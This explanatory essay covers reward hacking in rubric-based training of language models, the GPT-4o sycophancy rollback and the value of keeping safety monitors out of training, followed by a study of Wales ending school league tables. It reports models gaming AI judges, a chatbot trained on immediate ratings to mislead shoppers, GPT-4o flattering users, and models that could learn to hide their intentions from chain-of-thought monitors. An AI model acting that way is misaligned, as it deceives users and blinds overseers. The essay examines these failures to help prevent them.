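For medical advice and other open-ended questions, developers often score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model marks as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with one AI judge and kept a panel of three stronger judges for evaluation only. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), they counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met but that the whole panel rejected.

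With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. The judge typically erred by giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. The training score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not reveal the problem. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger and more expensive training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end, though the panel continued to reject 15 to 28 percent of the new credits.

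Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without consulting the panel. They had the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Four runs are not many, but if this holds more widely, developers could save their trusted judges for the final evaluation.

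Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric itself. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, but judges working without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A hidden judge that uses the same criteria as the training judge can catch the training judge's mistakes, but it will miss whatever the criteria leave out.

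### Choosing a checkpoint uses up some of the hidden score

Developers often save checkpoints throughout training and release the one that scores best on a withheld test. Using the test to choose a checkpoint makes it less independent, and the loss can be measured by counting leaked bits, as with Kaggle leaderboards. A choice among 64 checkpoints reveals at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits about the test, or 4.16 in the natural-logarithm units of KL divergence. The bound of Aouad and colleagues has the same form as an earlier result on selection bias, which limits the average exaggeration of the chosen checkpoint's score to σ√(2 × 4.16), or 2.9σ, where σ here is the typical chance error in one score. On a test of 1,000 questions that each checkpoint gets about half right, σ is 1.6 percentage points, so the average exaggeration is at most 4.6 points. It would be 3.7 points if the 64 errors were independent,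 but it is probably lower because neighbouring checkpoints share many mistakes.

The loss grows if developers reuse the same test. If they do ten training runs, starting each from the checkpoint they chose in the previous one, the final model could depend on 60 bits of information from the test, and the limit on the exaggeration rises by a factor of √10, to about 14 points. Developers who study the scores in detail and redesign their training to improve them can leak more than 60 bits.

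Even so, using the test this way may be worthwhile. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a stronger judge graded a model on 368 science questions every 20 training steps. The model's score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. Choosing the best of 30 checkpoints could have inflated the peak through luck by at most 7 points on average, so most of the decline was real. A developer who released the last checkpoint would have had a much worse model than the one at the peak.

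*EvalStop* (2026) automates this kind of decision by stopping a run after a set number of consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeping the best earlier checkpoint. In a simulator, it cut short 1.5 percent of healthy runs, compared with about 65 percent for a rule based on how much of the training was complete. The simulator assumed that chance errors in successive evaluations were independent, but repeated evaluations on the same questions would share some errors, so the real rate could differ.

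### Rewards that arrive in part or late

Yang and colleagues focused mainly on hiding part of the reward. At each training step, their method removes a new random selection of the rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It removes the same criteria for all 16 answers to a question so that the comparison between them stays fair.

Yang and colleagues find that hiding criteria leaves each answer's relative advantage the same on average, and a training algorithm does not hedge against random scoring as a cautious employee would. Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from noise. Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while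 the second's typically varies by only 1 point around its average. The less reliable signal may slow down the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition they have not confirmed.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores, as percentages, for their largest model (8 billion parameters). The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

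| Criteria hidden at each step | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Peak scores were about equal, and the researchers found no sign that hiding criteria slowed learning. After the peak, scores fell less with hidden criteria, but they still dropped 16.4 points on science when half were hidden, so the method weakened overoptimization without stopping it. On the medical questions, hiding 60 percent of the criteria gave a late score half a point lower than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and each figure comes from a single training run.

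Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which makes hiding individual criteria less effective. If two criteria both require a clear structure and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. Hiding similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and this improved the results in both subjects and at every model size.

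Few experiments deliberately delay a language model's reward. One of the closest is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which delayed the rating until the consequences of the model's advice were known. Its chatbot advised shoppers who could not see all of a product's features. A shopper who wanted an 8K television might rate the conversation highly after hearing that one was available, then discover that this was false. Training on immediate ratings therefore taught the chatbot to mislead people. For the delayed ratings, a language model first simulated what the shopper would buy and whether it met the shopper's needs, then gave a rating.

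The researchers tested both chatbots on 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After people learned what they had bought, satisfaction was 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. Buyers regretted 64 percent of purchases made with the first and 23 percent of those made with the second. The researchers also calculated how well each purchase served the shopper, from −1 if the product lacked the required feature to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one. The average was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second.

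The delay worked because it changed what the rating measured. By the time the rating was given, the chatbot could no longer raise it with false hopes. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the delay slowed learning, but their method largely avoids this problem because a simulated purchase takes very little time. Waiting for real outcomes would take much longer. If each of 600 training steps had to wait a day for its ratings, the run would take 600 days. Developers could collect many ratings at once, but they would then be training the model on answers from an older version of itself. A simulation has to predict the consequences reasonably well, which is easier for a television's resolution than for medical or career advice.

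### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had learned to tell users what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the episode to illustrate how overoptimization can lead to this behavior, known as sycophancy.

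OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It published no experiment that separated their effects, so the role of the user ratings is likely but unproven.

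OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, though none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the test and trial results.

The user trial was a poor check on this reward. OpenAI says that such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have looked like a success in the trial. The testers' impressions were not part of the reward, so they were more independent evidence, although they were vague and came from only a few people.

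The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old model undid the new reward's effects for users, but OpenAI did not promise to stop training on user ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one way it teaches its models how to behave. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it was changing how it collected and used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the delay that Liang and colleagues tested, though OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. In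 its second account, OpenAI announced that it would use new sycophancy tests when deciding on releases, and would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. Neither account reports that OpenAI removed the ratings from its rewards.

### Safety measures that developers keep out of training

Some measures are more useful to developers as a warning than as a reward. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's public report on the model's abilities and safety, refers to a practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, a model could learn to hide its intentions, and developers who monitor that reasoning would lose an important source of evidence.

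A measure can enter training by mistake even when the developer has decided to keep it out. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic disclosed such a mistake in training a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8 percent of the reinforcement learning cases, the code that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought. Anthropic was unsure how much this mattered, but said it might have affected how openly the model reasoned and how well it could keep secrets. The disclosure is useful because outsiders could not have discovered the mistake and would otherwise have trusted the model's written reasoning more than they should.

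Developers can keep a measure out of training and still use it to reject a bad model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains how this differs from training on the measure with an analogy about finding someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a phrase on the spot works well. Training on a safety test is like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds to the first person who can say the phrase, which does not work well because anyone can look it up first.

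The post acknowledges that selection does little if the test is weak. If only 1 percent of candidate models are safe, and safe models are twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being safe. Testing more candidates until one passes would not raise that chance.

Leaving a good measure out of training also has a drawback, because the model cannot learn from it. A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should train on some measures of a model's alignment (how well its aims match what people intend) and hold others in reserve. It notes that the choice affects both how well developers can measure alignment later and how much it would cost them to retrain. OpenAI faces this choice with its sycophancy tests. Adding them to the reward would probably make its models flatter people less,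 at least in the situations the tests cover, but OpenAI would then need new tests to find out whether the flattery had really stopped.

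## The end of published school performance tables in Wales

Developers can keep a model from learning from a measure by leaving it out of training. Similarly, schools may work less hard at something that nobody publishes. In July 2001, the Welsh government stopped publishing tables of secondary schools' exam results, while England, which had almost the same school system, kept its tables. This created a natural experiment, with Wales close to a treatment group and England close to a control group, although nobody had planned a study.

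### What the government withheld

Both countries had published the tables every year since 1992. The tables covered results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, and newspapers turned these results into rankings. The usual measure was the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above. Learner reports in *Wales to ditch league tables* that Welsh teachers and parents strongly opposed the tables in a consultation. A major complaint was that the tables ignored what schools in poor areas achieved.

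The reform withheld much less information than a hidden test does. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) reports that pupils still took exams of the same standard, inspectors still visited at least every six years, and local authorities still collected each school's results and questioned schools about them. Schools could also publish their own figures. In Cardiff, 12 of 17 secondary schools did so, and the other five had significantly worse results than the local average.

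The yearly public comparison of schools ended, but the information eventually became public anyway. TES, an education newspaper, reported that BBC Wales had published figures on pupils' progress at every secondary school, and commented that the Freedom of Information Act had made it impossible to withhold such data.

### How results changed

Burgess and colleagues first described the reform's effect in a working paper and reached the same main conclusions in a journal article, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013). They compared pupils who took GCSEs in 2000 and 2001 with those who took them between 2004 and 2008. The 2001 pupils belong in the first group because the government announced its decision just after their exams. The researchers left out pupils from 2002 and 2003, who had chosen their courses while schools still expected to appear in the tables.

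They then paired 193 Welsh schools with English schools that had similar average exam results, recent trends, poverty, ethnic mix, spending and local competition before the reform. The estimated effect is the change in Wales minus the change in England, which removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as easier exams.

| Paired schools | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
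| Wales, average GCSE points per pupil | 38.6 | 42.2 | +3.6 |
| England, average GCSE points per pupil | 38.7 | 44.5 | +5.8 |
| Wales, pupils with five good GCSEs | 49.8% | 54.6% | +4.8 |
| England, pupils with five good GCSEs | 46.4% | 54.7% | +8.3 |

Welsh results therefore kept rising, but more slowly than English ones. A teaching union raised the continued rise as an objection in BBC News' *Schools in Wales 'perform worse' after league table ban*. After adjustments for pupils' attainment at 14, school spending and other differences, the Welsh shortfall was 1.92 points per pupil and 3.4 percentage points in the share with five good GCSEs. A point is one grade, so *Abolishing school league tables in Wales* (Burgess, 2011) compares the loss to getting a D instead of a B in one subject. The loss, which the researchers describe as "per student per year", applies once to each year's group of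 pupils and does not build up over time.

Average points are better evidence than the share of pupils with five good GCSEs. The paired schools started almost level on points, and the English ones then moved ahead. On the GCSE share, the English schools started 3.4 percentage points behind and only caught up. The researchers had not matched schools on that share, so the English schools may just have had more pupils slightly below that threshold.

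The effect equals 0.086 of a standard deviation among pupils, enough to lower a pupil from the middle of the national distribution to about the 47th percentile. Whether that is large is a matter of judgment. Burgess and colleagues compare it to raising class sizes from 30 to 38, while the Institute for Fiscal Studies called it small in a 2024 report on Welsh education.

The losses were concentrated in schools with weaker pupils:

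| Schools, by pupils' attainment at 14 | Effect on average points | Effect on share with five good GCSEs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3.2 | −7.3 |
| Second quarter | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Third quarter | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Highest quarter | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |

Poverty gave a similar pattern. Schools in the poorest quarter lost 3.1 points, and those in the least poor quarter had no significant loss.

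### Whether something else caused the gap

A commentator in the TES article *It is perilous to say league tables improve results* dismissed the study's reasoning as "simplistic nonsense" because it attributes any faster improvement in England to the tables. Burgess and colleagues did look for other causes, though some of their checks are more convincing than others.

Differences in funding probably explain only a little of the loss. Over the whole period, the paired English schools spent about £4,150 per pupil and the Welsh ones about £3,720. Adjusting for spending, pupil mix, school size and local competition reduced the estimated loss from 2.33 to 1.92 points. Few families moved their children to private schools or across the border after the reform. A more cautious calculation, which averaged all the years before the reform and all the years after it, cut the estimate by about a third,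 to 1.2 points, which was still statistically significant, though only barely.

The researchers compared primary schools in the two countries because Wales had never published tables for them. A general decline in Welsh education would have affected these schools too, but their results improved relative to England's. The comparison is less reliable after 2005, when Wales stopped external tests at age 11 and the researchers had to rely on teachers' assessments, because teachers in the two countries may have marked differently.

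Vocational qualifications are a more serious problem for the study. Schools could count them as GCSEs, and some were worth as much as four good GCSEs. Bob Adams of the Welsh exam board suggested in TES's *Funding ‘keeps passes down’* that Welsh schools had been slower to adopt them. Entries in England rose from 1,882 in 2003–04 to 462,182 in 2009–10, according to TES's *How crackdown failed to end league table `gaming’*. Wolf (2011), a review for the British government, found that performance tables were encouraging schools to put 14- to 16-year-olds on courses of little or no value. The Education Policy Institute notes that most of the rise in headline results in both countries came after they began counting such qualifications in the mid-2000s. Inflated results in England could therefore explain part of the apparent loss in Wales.

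Burgess and colleagues reply that these qualifications supplied only 4.3 percent of the median English pupil's points in 2006, and 9.5 percent in the lowest-attaining tenth. For a pupil with the paired English schools' average of 44.5 points, 4.3 percent is 1.9 points, the same size as the whole estimated effect. Vocational courses could account for all of it only if Welsh pupils earned almost nothing from them and English pupils would have earned nothing from whatever they would otherwise have studied. Neither is likely, so these courses probably explain some of the gap but not most of it.

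The timing also suggests that they played some part. The estimated loss was about zero in 2004, 2.1 points in 2005, 3.9 in 2006, 2.6 in 2007 and 2.0 in 2008. England introduced new versions of these qualifications in 2005 and Wales followed in 2007, so the loss peaked while only England had them. The 2008 figure avoids that difference, but it relies on teachers' assessments of where the Welsh pupils had started, because Wales had abolished its tests at 14 by then.

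### Whether pupils learned less

Even a real fall in exam results might not mean that pupils learned less. English schools still had a reason to drill pupils for the exams, and Welsh schools may have used that time for something more worthwhile.

Burgess and colleagues' main argument against this is that the loss was about as large on average points, which newspapers did not use to rank schools, as on the share of pupils with five good GCSEs. This rules out one kind of gaming, concentrating on pupils who would narrowly miss a C. If English schools had lifted an extra 3.4 percent of pupils over the line by one grade each, average points would have risen by only 0.03. But both measures come from the same exams and include the same vocational courses. Practising exam technique would raise both, so comparing them cannot show how much of the English gain came from teaching to the test.

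That requires a different test, like the ones Koretz and Linn gave American pupils. The closest available test is PISA, which the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives to a sample of 15-year-olds every few years. Burgess argues that schools cannot prepare for PISA, so Welsh pupils should have done well if their schools had been providing a broader education. The table shows England's lead over Wales, calculated from scores in Rees and Taylor's *Is there a 'crisis' in Welsh education?* and Senedd Research's *How did Wales perform in PISA 2025?* (2026).

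| PISA round | Science | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| 2009 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| 2012 | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 2025 | 40 | 36 | 38 |

These figures provide no evidence that Welsh pupils gained skills that GCSEs did not measure. They are also only weak evidence that ending the tables caused the gap, because Wales first took part separately in PISA in 2006 and has no score from before the reform. A loss of 0.086 standard deviations would equal about 9 PISA points, which could be most of the gap in 2006 but less than a quarter of the gap in 2025. The Institute for Fiscal Studies thinks that biases in who takes part, and in the scores of pupils who take the test in Welsh, probably amount to less than 10 points, but a bias of that size could account for much of the change between 2006 and 2009.

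PISA later became a less independent measure too. After the poor 2009 results, the Welsh education minister, Leighton Andrews, set a target of reaching the top 20 countries by 2015. His successor replaced this with a target score of 500, and Rees and Taylor report that Wales was revising its main GCSEs to match more closely what PISA tests. The government still does not use PISA to judge individual schools, but the 2006 and 2009 results are the most useful as an outside check because they came before these targets.

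Burgess acknowledges that pupils and teachers might have benefited in ways that exams don't measure, such as lower stress. Rees and Taylor cite a survey in which seven-year-olds in Wales reported greater well-being than those in England, but this is weak evidence about the effects of a reform in secondary schools. Critics also argue that league tables divide schools by ability and social class, but Burgess and colleagues found no significant reduction in either division after Wales abandoned its tables.

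### Why publication mattered

The losses in Wales were much the same whether or not a school had many competitors nearby, which suggests that parents' use of the tables to choose schools was not the main reason. A lack of official information is also an unlikely explanation, because officials could see the results throughout. Burgess and colleagues suspect that weak schools in England worked harder because they feared public embarrassment. That would explain why the best Welsh schools, which had never had much to fear, were unaffected. In Lazear's model, Wales reduced the reward for good results but left the test as predictable as before.

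The fear seems to have worked even though the rankings were often unfair. TES mentions research suggesting that English tables gave an inaccurate picture of achievement in up to four in ten schools.

Ending the Welsh tables resembles retiring an AI benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, because a good score then brings less public credit. However, a developer can still compete on other public tests, whereas Welsh schools had no other national ranking. The Welsh case differs from hidden tests such as ARC-AGI, because developers who cannot see the questions still expect a published score and so have just as much reason to build a capable model.

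### What Wales did next

In 2010, the Welsh government responded to the study by pointing out that results were still rising, and Andrews said the coming PISA scores would show whether the government's approach had worked. When the scores arrived, he called them evidence of "systemic failure". In February 2011 he announced a national system for grading schools. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* claims that publicity for the study contributed to this reversal.

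The new system put secondary schools into five bands. Hughes (2013), in *School banding*, explains that the bands depended on how schools performed relative to one another, so a school could improve and still drop a band if others improved faster. Dauncey (2014), in *Model for categorising schools announced*, describes the system that replaced banding, which used categories, also covered primary schools and produced its first results in January 2015.

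Banding was a chance to repeat the natural experiment in reverse, but there seems to be no comparable study of its effects. PISA scores are inconclusive. Welsh mathematics scores rose from 468 in 2012 to 487 in 2018, while the government was rating schools, but reading and science scores hardly changed. Mathematics scores had fallen to 456 by 2025, with most of the drop between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic disrupted schools in many countries.

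Wales then began to withhold school results again. Senedd Research's *How are school accountability and performance measures changing?* (2019) explains that in 2018 the government stopped publishing schools' results in national reading and numeracy tests, and their teachers' assessments of pupils. The education minister, Kirsty Williams, argued that using assessments to judge schools could corrupt them. Welsh schools had been concentrating on pupils at the border between grades C and D, and entering some pupils for exams too early. From 2019, only a pupil's first attempt counted towards the school's figures, and a new points measure rewarded improvement at every grade. The Welsh Government (2022) also ended the categories, and told schools to evaluate themselves and publish summaries of their improvement plans.

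The Institute for Fiscal Studies thinks weak outside accountability and limited use of data are among the more likely reasons for Wales's low scores. It recommends regular national figures on pupils' skills and a report card for each school, which would give parents more information without bringing back league tables.
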